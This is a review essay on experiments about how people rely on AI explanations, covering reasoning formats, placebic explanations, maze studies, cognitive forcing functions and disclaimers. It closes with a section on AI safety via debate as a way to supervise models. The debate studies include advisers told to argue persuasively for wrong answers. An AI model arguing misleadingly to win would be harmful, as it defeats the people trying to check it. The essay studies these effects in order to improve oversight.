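The same reasoning can be written as a sequence of steps, a plan followed by its execution, or a series of smaller questions. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six formats with 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 wrote reasoning in each format for arithmetic, factual and logic problems. The researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six formats, then added one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, to some of the texts.

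In the error-finding task, each participant saw one problem in all six formats and looked for a faulty step in each. The table shows how often people reported an error in correct reasoning (false alarms), how often they identified the faulty step when there was one, and which format they preferred overall.

| Format | Overall favourite | False alarms | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
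| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common answer from five attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Lim and colleagues stress the mismatch between the formats people like and those that help them. The most popular format, a plan followed by steps, was among the worst for finding errors. Plain step-by-step reasoning was the best, and people also rated it highest for ease of understanding and for how much they would rely on it.

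The mismatch between people's preferences and their performance is smaller than it first appears. The plan led in popularity by only 13 votes to 11. The largest group, 16 of the 50 people, said plain step-by-step reasoning made errors easiest to detect, and it did turn out best for that. The largest group for locating errors, 13 people, chose the series of smaller questions, with which people located 90.5% of them. Lim and colleagues point out that this format also produced the most false alarms, but each false-alarm figure rests on about two dozen responses, so the difference between 7.7% and 20.8% is roughly two mistakes against five.

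The difference in locating errors between the plain format and the plan is too large to attribute easily to chance, even in a sample of this size. This is good evidence that layout can matter, but it is less clear why, because each format came from a different prompt and the texts also varied in length, wording and level of detail. A plan may distract readers from the calculations, or its steps may have been longer. Comparisons with the last two formats in the table are less reliable, because only those two had planted errors in the factual problems.

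Seeing one problem six times probably also made errors easier to find, since a participant could compare a faulty version with a correct one. Randomizing the order of the formats makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the detection rates typical of ordinary use. Both Lim's and Park's participants also knew they were supposed to look for errors. A user who only wants an answer may not read the reasoning at all, so people probably catch a smaller share of errors in everyday use.

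## Why do people accept a wrong recommendation once it is explained?

Researchers have proposed several answers. People may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, whatever the explanation contains. Reading a case for one answer may make it harder to think of reasons for another. Fluent text may make readers feel they understand, so they stop checking. Checking may also be too much work. Or people may reason sensibly but overestimate how hard it is to explain a wrong answer convincingly.

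More than one of these accounts may be true of the same reader, but they predict harm from explanations in different situations. Each also has to be consistent with the experiments in which explanations did no harm.

### Does any reason work?

The idea that any reason will do goes back to a field experiment at a library copying machine, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

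| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and her colleagues concluded that people often follow a script in which they agree to a favour if they are given a reason, without attending to what the reason is. In the original experiment, this happened only when the favour was small. When it was big, people did pay attention, and an empty reason did not make them more likely to agree.

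The figures are also very uncertain. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (Gelman, 2024) that only 15 or 16 people heard each version of the small request. The 33-point gain from an empty reason has a standard error of 14 points. Across both sizes of favour, 37.5% agreed without a reason, 50% with an empty one and 62.5% with a real one, so the real reason did better than the empty one. For the small favour, 60% agreed without a reason, and for the big one, 76% refused when given an empty reason. These results contradict a passage Gelman quotes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people rejected requests without a reason and accepted almost any explanation.

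*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) revisited Langer's copying machine experiment and found that people did pay attention to the reason. They agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick". Two further studies also did not reproduce the original result, although Gelman notes that the wording differed from Langer's. Langer's group replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one that made the experiment famous.

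Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested the idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition advice with a real explanation, an empty one or none. Eiband and colleagues conclude that empty explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. But with only 30 people in three groups, the study could have missed a large difference between the two. It also measured how much people said they trusted the system, not whether they followed wrong advice. Lai and Tan's result is more relevant because their participants followed recommendations more often even when the explanations had random content.

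Several studies suggest that the quality of an explanation matters, as well as its presence. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy in Intelligent Systems*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. In a master's thesis, Papenmeier found that nonsensical explanations can reduce trust. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave a plausible but bogus explanation than when it gave none.

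These results don't necessarily contradict Eiband's. A highlight on an irrelevant part of a photograph gives the reader a new reason to reject the recommendation, which an empty explanation doesn't.

### Losing sight of the alternatives

Derek Koehler's 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, covered experiments in which people explained why something might be true, or imagined that it was, and then became more confident that it was true. Koehler proposed that people who do this temporarily assume it is true. The assumption affects how they see the problem and interpret the evidence, and what further information they look for, and they find it hard to drop afterwards.

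In many such experiments the experimenter chose the hypothesis, so participants had no reason to treat the choice as evidence. Koehler's account therefore differs from the idea that an explanation signals competence. Under his account, even a reader who knows that an explanation comes from an unreliable source could take the other answers less seriously after reading it.

Later work suggests that a second explanation can reduce the effect. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that people became less biased when they explained a plausible alternative outcome, even one that was not the direct opposite of the first.

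It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI advice. People in these experiments mostly produced the explanation themselves, which takes more thought than reading one. Also, a reader choosing between two buttons will still know that the other answer exists, though they may forget the reasons for it.

If a one-sided case narrows people's thinking, arguments for the other side should widen it. Bansal's explanations of two answers did not significantly improve accuracy. In Si's experiment, people shown both sides accepted fewer wrong verdicts but also fewer right ones. This drop in acceptance fits Koehler's account, since a one-sided text would hold the reader's attention on its answer whether or not the answer is right. The drop fits just as well if readers take an opposing argument as a sign that the AI is unsure.

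Changing when people see an explanation is a better test of whether it narrows their thinking. It should do so less for people who have already worked out an answer, because they have some reasons of their own. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) cites several studies in which explanations shown before people had formed a view acted as an anchor, a starting point from which people moved too little. But a bare recommendation can be an anchor too. To show that the explanation is responsible, an experimenter would have to vary both whether people answer first and whether they see an explanation.

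### The feeling of having understood

A reader who can follow every sentence of an explanation may conclude that the answer makes sense without checking further. In Kim's experiment, far fewer participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer when it came with an explanation, which is consistent with this.

How clear an explanation feels can also be a poor guide to whether it helps. Casolin and colleagues found that examples seemed clearer but were associated with more reliance on wrong advice. They also describe a study by Chen and colleagues in which participants found highlighted features easier to use but were more accurate with examples. The two studies disagree about which style feels clearer, but in both, the style that seemed clearer was associated with worse decisions.

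None of this shows that the feeling of understanding an explanation causes people to accept wrong advice. Readers may feel that they understand an explanation because they already agree with its conclusion. To test the cause, an experimenter would need to change only how easy a text is to read and keep its facts and errors the same. Steyvers's long explanations came fairly close to this test, since they raised confidence without helping readers tell right answers from wrong ones. But a longer text is not easier to read, and readers may have taken the length as a sign of knowledge.

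In a series of maze experiments, the explanation that was easiest to take in made people accept wrong advice less often.

### When checking is too much work

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people choose, not necessarily consciously, between engaging with the task and relying on the AI. Engaging means solving the task themselves or checking the AI's answer, which takes time and mental effort. Relying on the AI takes almost no time or effort but sometimes leads to a wrong answer. People choose whichever strategy seems to offer the better balance of benefits and drawbacks.

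Vasconcelos and colleagues set this out in words, but a simple formula captures the main idea. Suppose that checking always reveals and corrects a mistake. Checking is then worthwhile when

(chance that the AI is wrong) × (value of a right answer) > (cost of checking)

An explanation helps if it makes checking the recommendation easier than solving the problem unaided. It saves little effort when the task is already easy, and none when the explanation is as hard to work through as the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found no benefit because they fell into one of these two cases. For example, judging the tone of a review is easy without help, and following an argument about a law-school question takes about as much effort as answering it.

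The team tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of them reachable. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, except in the fourth study. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this route always went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

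The five studies involved 731 people in all, because the second and third reused participants from earlier ones.

| Study | Participants | What the experimenters compared | Acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Highlighted route or no explanation | Lower with the route in hard mazes, no clear difference in easy or medium ones |
| 2 | 340 | Highlighted route or written directions ("left, up, right...") | Lower with the route in medium and hard mazes |
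| 3 | 286 | Routes that stopped or turned blue at the wall, compared with the earlier conditions, in hard mazes | Zero with the blue route |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer, in hard mazes | Lower with the larger bonus, and lower with the route |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up to get an explanation | Not measured |

The first study gives the strongest support, because the experimenters registered their hypotheses in advance and the fourth study reproduced the result for hard mazes. They also expected a benefit in medium mazes but didn't find one. The second study is a weaker comparison because the experimenters didn't randomly assign people to the two kinds of explanation. Everyone who saw written directions joined later.

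In the third study, which was exploratory, fifteen people saw the route that turned blue at the wall. Each received three wrong recommendations, and nobody followed any of them. Vasconcelos and colleagues infer that people won't follow an AI when they know it is wrong. That is plausible, but the result is little evidence about ordinary explanations, because a program that can mark the exact step where its route breaks the rules could itself reject the route.

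In the fourth study, higher stakes made people more careful. The AI was wrong on four of the 16 mazes, so a check that always worked was worth an average of 0.25 cents per maze with the small bonus and 12.5 cents with the large one. The comparison pools people who did and did not see explanations, so it supports the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, but it doesn't show that explanations help more when the stakes are higher.

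The fifth study measured how much people valued explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only a recommendation, or earn less and get an explanation as well. The experimenters adjusted the lower payment over five choices to estimate how much each person would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for the route than for written directions. This suggests that they valued explanations that saved effort. It doesn't show what they did with the saved effort, since someone who only wanted a quick reason to agree might also have given up credits for the route.

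The written directions help test whether an explanation persuades people just by being there, as a sign of competence. They were long, detailed and probably tedious to trace through a maze. If their presence alone persuaded people, those who saw them should have followed wrong advice more often than those who saw only the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no difference at any level of difficulty. In hard mazes, the gap between these two groups was about 0.1 on the statistical model's scale, compared with about 1.9 between the recommendation alone and the highlighted route.

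This is evidence against the competence account, but only from one kind of interface. To keep the interface from affecting trust, the experimenters gave the AI no name, called its answers suggestions, and did not tell people how accurate it was. Small changes of this kind had altered the results in pilot studies. A list of turns may also look less impressive than a paragraph of reasons.

The effort model explains why explanations help in some experiments and make no difference in others, but not why acceptance of wrong advice sometimes rises. A reader who finds an explanation too hard to check can ignore it and should then act like someone who never saw one. For acceptance to rise, the explanation must change something in the formula other than the effort of checking. It could make the reader think that the AI is less likely to be wrong, which would make checking seem less worthwhile even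 if it takes no more effort.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue that, when a person makes a single decision with AI advice, an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. By their account, it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful to how the model produced its answer. An argument that had no part in producing the answer can still help if the reader can check it. An accurate list of the model's thousands of numerical weights doesn't help, because the reader can't use it to verify the recommendation.

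Their main example is also a maze. The AI predicts whether there is a way through and draws the route. A person who saw only the answer would have to trust it or solve the maze, but with the route they can trace the line, accept the answer if the line crosses no walls, and spend time only on the mazes where the AI has failed. Many problems in computer science likewise take very long to solve, although a solution is quick to check. When answers are easy to check, even an AI that is usually wrong can be useful. Fok and Weld describe a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that classifies only 10% correctly but lets the person see when it is right. The person accepts those 10% and classifies 80% of the rest correctly, for a total of 82%.

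Small changes to the task can make the same explanation useless:

- If the drawn route is illegal, it proves only that this route fails. There may still be another way through, so the reader can confirm a "yes" but not refute it.
- If the question is which of three exits is closest, a legal route to one of them does not show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest route to all three would solve this. But the reader would still have to trust that each one really is the shortest.
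- If the question is factual, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source may settle it. Highlighting a sentence in a review doesn't settle whether the review is positive, because the rest of the text may outweigh it.

To support the claim, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They count five in which explained advice led to complementary performance, and they judge that in all five the explanation let people verify the answer. They mark three more as unclear, including Bansal's, because people also achieved complementary performance when shown only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

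Excluding those three is reasonable, but it shows a problem with using complementary performance as the measure, which depends on how good the people and the AI are to begin with. An explanation could improve people's decisions considerably and still count as a failure here if those decisions were no more accurate than the AI's own.

Some results also show that being able to verify an answer is not always enough. In easy mazes, people could verify the highlighted route at a glance but gained nothing from it, because they could solve the maze almost as quickly themselves. The written directions also contained everything needed to verify the answer, but using them was too much work. Fok and Weld allow for this by writing that verification is a matter of degree and that an explanation must make it easy enough. Read this way, their claim is close to the effort model.

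Other explanations help even though people can't use them to verify the answer. In Kim's experiment, people followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, although a contradiction doesn't reveal which answer is right. Fok and Weld give a similar example, in which a model diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung. They expect such cases to be rare, because an AI often makes a mistake for a credible reason. An AI can also give a correct answer for a bad reason, which may lead a careful reader to reject it.

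The heat maps that helped experts in the ETH Zurich manufacturing study are harder to explain. They may have made checking easier by showing the experts where to look for a fault. But heat maps on X-rays also showed Jabbour's clinicians where to look, and brought no clear benefit. An inspector may be able to see a fault once it is marked, while a clinician may still not know what a shadow on an X-ray means. That would fit the claim, but it is an interpretation made after the results were known. If researchers decide whether an explanation was verifiable only once they know whether it helped, no result can count against the claim. They could avoid this by first measuring how long people take to check an answer with the explanation, and how long they take to solve the same problem alone.

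In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledged that developers have few ways to produce explanations that are much easier to check than the task, and suggested building some.

### A sensible inference from a mistaken premise

Even people who are paying attention and making an effort may accept a wrong answer if it is well explained. When one person advises another, a convincing reason is usually good evidence that the advice is right, because someone who is wrong often struggles to produce one. The inference fails if the adviser can justify wrong answers almost as well as right ones.

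Suppose that an AI gives 1,000 recommendations and 700 are right. It produces a convincing explanation for 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, which makes 665 and 240. A reader who comes across a convincing explanation is therefore looking at one of 905 recommendations, of which 665 are right. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief,

chance of being right = (0.7 × 0.95) ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80) ≈ 0.73

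The reader should have been 70% sure before reading the explanation and should be only 73% sure afterwards.

Now take a reader who believes that wrong answers come with a convincing explanation only 20% of the time. This reader expects 60 convincing explanations for wrong answers instead of 240:

chance of being right = (0.7 × 0.95) ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20) ≈ 0.92

Two readers use the same rule and read the same text, but the second is far too confident because they underestimate how often wrong answers sound convincing.

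Whether this leads to a bad decision depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If following a wrong recommendation is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, a person should accept only when at least 75% sure. Neither reader would then accept a recommendation without an explanation. After a convincing explanation, the well-informed reader would be only 73% sure and would still decline. The other reader would accept every recommendation that came with a convincing explanation, including 80% of the wrong ones. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the two readers make the same choices despite their different confidence.

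The example also shows that a weak explanation can be more informative than a strong one. Only 35 of the 95 recommendations without a convincing explanation are right, so a reader who knows this and sees a weak explanation should go from 70% to 37% sure that the recommendation is right. A strong explanation should make the reader only slightly more than 70% sure.

The 80% figure is invented, but it is not far-fetched for language models. Kim's participants thought the explanations justified wrong answers about as well as right ones. But nobody in these experiments asked people how often they expected a wrong answer to come with a good explanation, so there is no direct evidence that they hold the mistaken belief.

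### Which observations separate the accounts?

Many of the best-known results could have several causes. If people accept both right and wrong advice more often when it is explained, they may be reacting to the presence of an explanation, overlooking the alternatives, enjoying a feeling of understanding, or overestimating what a good explanation proves. Telling these causes apart requires more specific observations.

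| Observation | Fits well | Fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Random explanations raised agreement (Lai and Tan) | Sign of competence | Effort of checking |
| Poor explanations lowered trust or agreement (Nourani and colleagues, Papenmeier) | Mistaken premise | Sign of competence |
| A highlighted route cut acceptance of wrong advice, written directions did not (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Effort of checking | Feeling of understanding |
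| Longer text raised confidence but not discrimination (Steyvers and colleagues) | Sign of competence, feeling of understanding, mistaken premise | Effort of checking |
| Arguments for both sides lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers (Si and colleagues) | Lost alternatives, mistaken premise | None clearly |

Few of these mismatches refute the explanation they challenge. The maze result is compatible with the view that fluent text replaces checking, because a line drawn through a wall is visibly wrong, while a mistake in a smooth paragraph may be hidden. Lai and Tan's random explanations would fit the mistaken premise if participants didn't notice that they were random. Jakubik and colleagues also describe a version of the competence account in which people form a general impression of how good the AI is and then stop examining individual recommendations. In that version, a bad explanation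 could still spoil the impression.

Each participant in Kim's experiment saw explained and unexplained answers from the same fictional AI, and participants followed the explained ones more often. If explanations mainly made the AI look competent, they should also have made people readier to accept its unexplained answers. The difference suggests an effect tied to the particular answer, though the contrast between the two kinds may have exaggerated it.

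The accounts also differ on how experience should affect people. Someone with a mistaken idea of how well wrong answers can be explained should correct it after seeing enough explained wrong answers, but someone who finds checking too laborious has no such reason to change. Marusich's readers got feedback after every decision, and the neutral explanations still made them follow the AI more often. But the AI was wrong in only about five to seven of 20 decisions, which gave readers little to learn from, and the published comparison does not separate early decisions from late ones.

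The effect of the stakes also fits either account. People in the maze study followed wrong advice less often when a right answer paid more, as the effort model implies, and Langer's participants stopped responding to an empty reason when the favour was big. Laboratory studies that pay a few cents per answer may therefore overstate how uncritical people are when a decision matters to them. It is unsafe to assume this holds for doctors, though, because they also have little time. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians said they could not work through explanations for individual patients and asked for evidence that the tool had passed clinical tests.

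## What helps people reject wrong recommendations?

If people follow wrong advice because checking it is laborious, or because one good argument keeps them from considering alternatives, designers could make them pause, warn them, or show them opposing arguments. But a remedy that only makes people suspicious will lead them to reject good advice too.

### Suspicion without better judgement

Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each biography and was right about eight. One group saw only the recommendations. Another also saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "she" or "husband". The highlights came from two models that relied on different words but gave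 the same recommendations for these biographies.

Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the highlights showed gendered words than when they showed job-related ones, because they suspected bias. Their suspicion was justified, but it did not make them more accurate. They were right 58.0% of the time with gendered highlights, 56.9% with job-related ones and 59.5% with none, differences that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

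The choice of biographies helps explain this. Twelve of the 14 recommendations matched the stereotype that men are professors and women are teachers, and half of those twelve were wrong. A participant who rejected all twelve and accepted the other two would have scored 8 out of 14, the same as one who accepted all 14. The highlights gave people a reason to distrust the model but no way to tell which of its stereotyped recommendations were wrong.

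Without highlights, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers but only 22% of the men. Gendered highlights halved this gap, and job-related highlights widened it. Gendered highlights therefore made decisions fairer as measured by equal error rates, although Gallaga quotes De-Arteaga as saying that the explanations don't lead people to "better quality decisions or fairer decisions". The gap shrank because people made fewer of these mistakes about women and more about men, not because they got better at spotting the AI's errors.

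Understanding an algorithm can also make people reject advice they should have taken. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees who decide how many of each product a fashion company sends to each of its stores. For half of the decisions, the advice came from a simple rule, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, it came from a machine-learning model they could not follow, which used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

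Employees overruled the simple rule more often than the less interpretable algorithm. According to Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, this led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and lower revenue when the two algorithms performed about equally well. In interviews, employees described making up stories about why the rule had produced a certain number, then correcting the number. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting.

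The comparison does not isolate the effect of being able to understand the algorithm, because the two algorithms used different data and employees knew that colleagues had helped develop and test the complex one. The researchers think this involvement partly explains why employees trusted it. Knowing how a rule works in general is also different from reading a case for one recommendation. But the study shows that a drop in acceptance can do harm, which is easy to miss in laboratory studies of overreliance.

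### Making people think before they see the advice

In medicine, a cognitive forcing function is anything that interrupts a snap judgement at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three of them on explained AI advice:

- Participants chose an answer, then saw the advice and could change their minds.
- Participants waited 30 seconds before the advice appeared.
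- Participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with something lower in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and listed how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. It picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested removing something else. Participants could spot the mistake by looking at the photograph, since the overlooked ingredient was on the plate.

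The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove. The middle column covers two ordinary designs that presented the advice and explanation immediately. One of them also gave the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure.

| | No AI | Explained advice at once | Explained advice with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
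| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing functions reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 16 points (a standardised difference of 0.36) and raised correct choices in those cases by 19 points (0.66). People who stopped following the AI mostly chose the right ingredient rather than another wrong one. But on meals where the AI was wrong, people given the forcing functions still did much worse than people who had no AI.

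Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have offset this gain by doing worse when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues don't report accuracy on those meals separately, but the averages imply that it fell from about 72% to 67%. On these rough figures, d' rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. The forcing functions seem to have made people both better at judging the advice and warier of it, though the published results include no test of that.

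Forcing functions helped less on the full task, which also required choosing the best substitute. When the AI was wrong, 9% of people with a forcing function got both ingredients right, compared with 3% of those who saw the advice immediately and 18% of those without AI. Acceptance of the whole incorrect suggestion fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant drop.

The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so the results don't show whether committing to an answer helps or whether spending some time without the advice is enough. The forcing functions may also work just as well when recommendations come without explanations, but no group saw advice that way.

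### Who benefits, and who minds?

According to the abstract of the meal study, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings show a milder trade-off. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was significant.

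Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, a personality trait meaning how much someone enjoys mental effort. When high scorers were made to think, their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their willingness to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Both drops were significant, and low scorers showed neither.

The researchers conclude that people with a high need for cognition also benefited more than people with a low need, and warn that forcing functions could widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this is weak. When the AI was wrong, correct identification of the ingredient rose by 21 points among people who scored high and 17 points among people who scored low, both significant increases. On the full task, the gains were nine points and three points, and only the first was significant. The paper reports no direct test of whether the two groups'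 gains differ.

A loan-approval experiment by Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people with high and low need for cognition. It doesn't contradict the meal study, because it compared explanation styles rather than forcing functions. But it gives little reason to design different interfaces for the two groups.

### Warnings, marked words and missing answers

Language models usually give their answer and reasons in one piece of text, which a designer can change more easily than the timing of a conversation. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three changes to such text in a preregistered experiment with 400 participants. Each person answered two hard LSAT questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars, first alone and then again after reading advice from GPT-4o with an explanation. About half of the advice was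 bad.

One group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. A second group saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. For a third group, the researchers marked words in red or pink if the model had given them a low probability. For the fourth, they left out the final answer, so people had to work out GPT-4o's recommendation from the argument or calculation.

The table gives the results for the LSAT questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

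| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain words marked | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

The disclaimer worked best, as people followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. Marking uncertain words mainly made people harder to convince. It reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points, but also of right advice by 14. When a person and the AI disagree, marking uncertain words therefore reduces mistakes only if the AI is right less than about 56% of the time.

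Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), the only significant improvement in 12 comparisons, some of which used overlapping data. The p-values also seem to come from one-sided tests, since two groups with the same rate get a p-value of 0.5, while a two-sided test would give a value close to 1. A two-sided test would roughly double the 0.04. The study used only two questions and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups, so the evidence for the disclaimer is tentative but worth following up.

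It also failed to carry over to the jars, where none of the changes improved appropriate reliance. Leaving out the answer had the largest effect, because people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. The share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and towards bad advice from 85% to 57%. Discrimination was about 0.3 both times. Many people apparently didn't think either good or bad advice was worth the arithmetic.

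People also took the longest when the advice left out the answer. On the jars, people given this version spent almost twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people given the unchanged version. Advice with marked words took somewhat longer to read too, while the disclaimer added almost no time. People who saw marked words rated the advice as significantly less accurate, less helpful and less reassuring.

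The marked words may have helped so little partly because the probability a model gives a word is not the probability that the word is correct. A model may split its probability between "large" and "big" when either would state the same fact, or give a high probability to every word in a false sentence. Participants saw a key to the colours but weren't told how the researchers had calculated them.

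The disclaimer was the same every time, and Bo and colleagues expect that people who see it every day will stop noticing it. Each participant saw it only four times.

### Choosing not to look

All of these remedies assume that people want to know whether the advice is sound. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this assumption with a lending decision. According to the registered design, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), participants decided whether a private lender should approve two real $10,000 loans or only one. They could look at an AI's prediction of the default risk and, separately, at an explanation of that prediction.

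Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents. The others received a dollar that depended on repayment, which gave them a financial reason to follow a good prediction. This second group looked at the prediction more often but also avoided the explanation more often. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that avoidance was 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, higher in the second group, which implies a rate of about 54% rather than 45%.

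The explanations could reveal that the AI had marked down applicants for being women or not being white, and participants who learned this were more likely to override the recommendation. Chan interprets people's avoidance of the explanations as willful ignorance, meaning that they wanted to profit from the prediction without finding out what it was based on. The evidence for this is that the avoidance faded when the explanation was framed as purely financial or when the applicants' demographics were hidden. If people had only wanted to save time, the framing should have made little difference.

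A second experiment suggests that people also neglect explanations for a less troubling reason. Participants could pay for an explanation that would have complemented what they already knew and made their predictions more accurate, but they offered less than it was worth to them. Chan attributes this to a failure to think through how they would use the explanation in each possible case.

These results concern explanations that reveal unfairness, so they may not apply to a doctor checking a diagnosis or a programmer checking code. But a lender whose staff earn commission can't assume they will read an explanation just because it is available.

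### Adding an opponent

A forcing function leaves people to find the objections themselves, whereas in debate a second model raises them. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Two models argue for different answers in front of a judge, and each can attack the other's claims. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so the judge can reach the right answer without being able to work it out alone.

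The two-sided explanations in Palod's and Si's experiments were weaker than a debate because neither argument responded to the other. A reader who saw one claim contradict another still had to work out which was false. In a debate, the opponent can point to the false claim and quote the evidence against it.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge can often ask questions. The adviser defends the wrong answer as forcefully as the right one. This is similar to the explained advice described in earlier sections, except that the wrong explanations come from an adviser instructed to win.

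Much of the work uses multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters can read the story, but the judge can't, or has too little time to finish it. This lets the experimenter control how much less the judge knows than the debaters, while each question still has a known right answer.

The first results on debate were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments for a right and a wrong answer to questions about a story. Judges who read the arguments were no more accurate than judges who didn't, although short extracts that people chose from the story did help. In a follow-up that year, they added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still performed about the same with or without the arguments.

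Michael and colleagues obtained a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The debaters were again people, but the exchanges were longer, and the judges saw only the parts of the story that debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. Michael and colleagues traced about half of the errors in consultancies to advisers who kept the relevant evidence from the judge. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. In debates, 46% of the errors came from mistakes by the debater with the right answer, which more skilful debaters should make less often.

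In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models debate the answers to questions about stories. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor any arguments. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Greater persuasiveness is a concern when explanations are one-sided, but it can help in a debate if the side defending the true answer has better material.

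Part of the gain over 60% comes from evidence. Judges who had never seen the story learned what was in it from the debate, and Parrish's extracts had helped even without arguments. Measuring what the arguments add would require a third group of judges who see only the same quotations.

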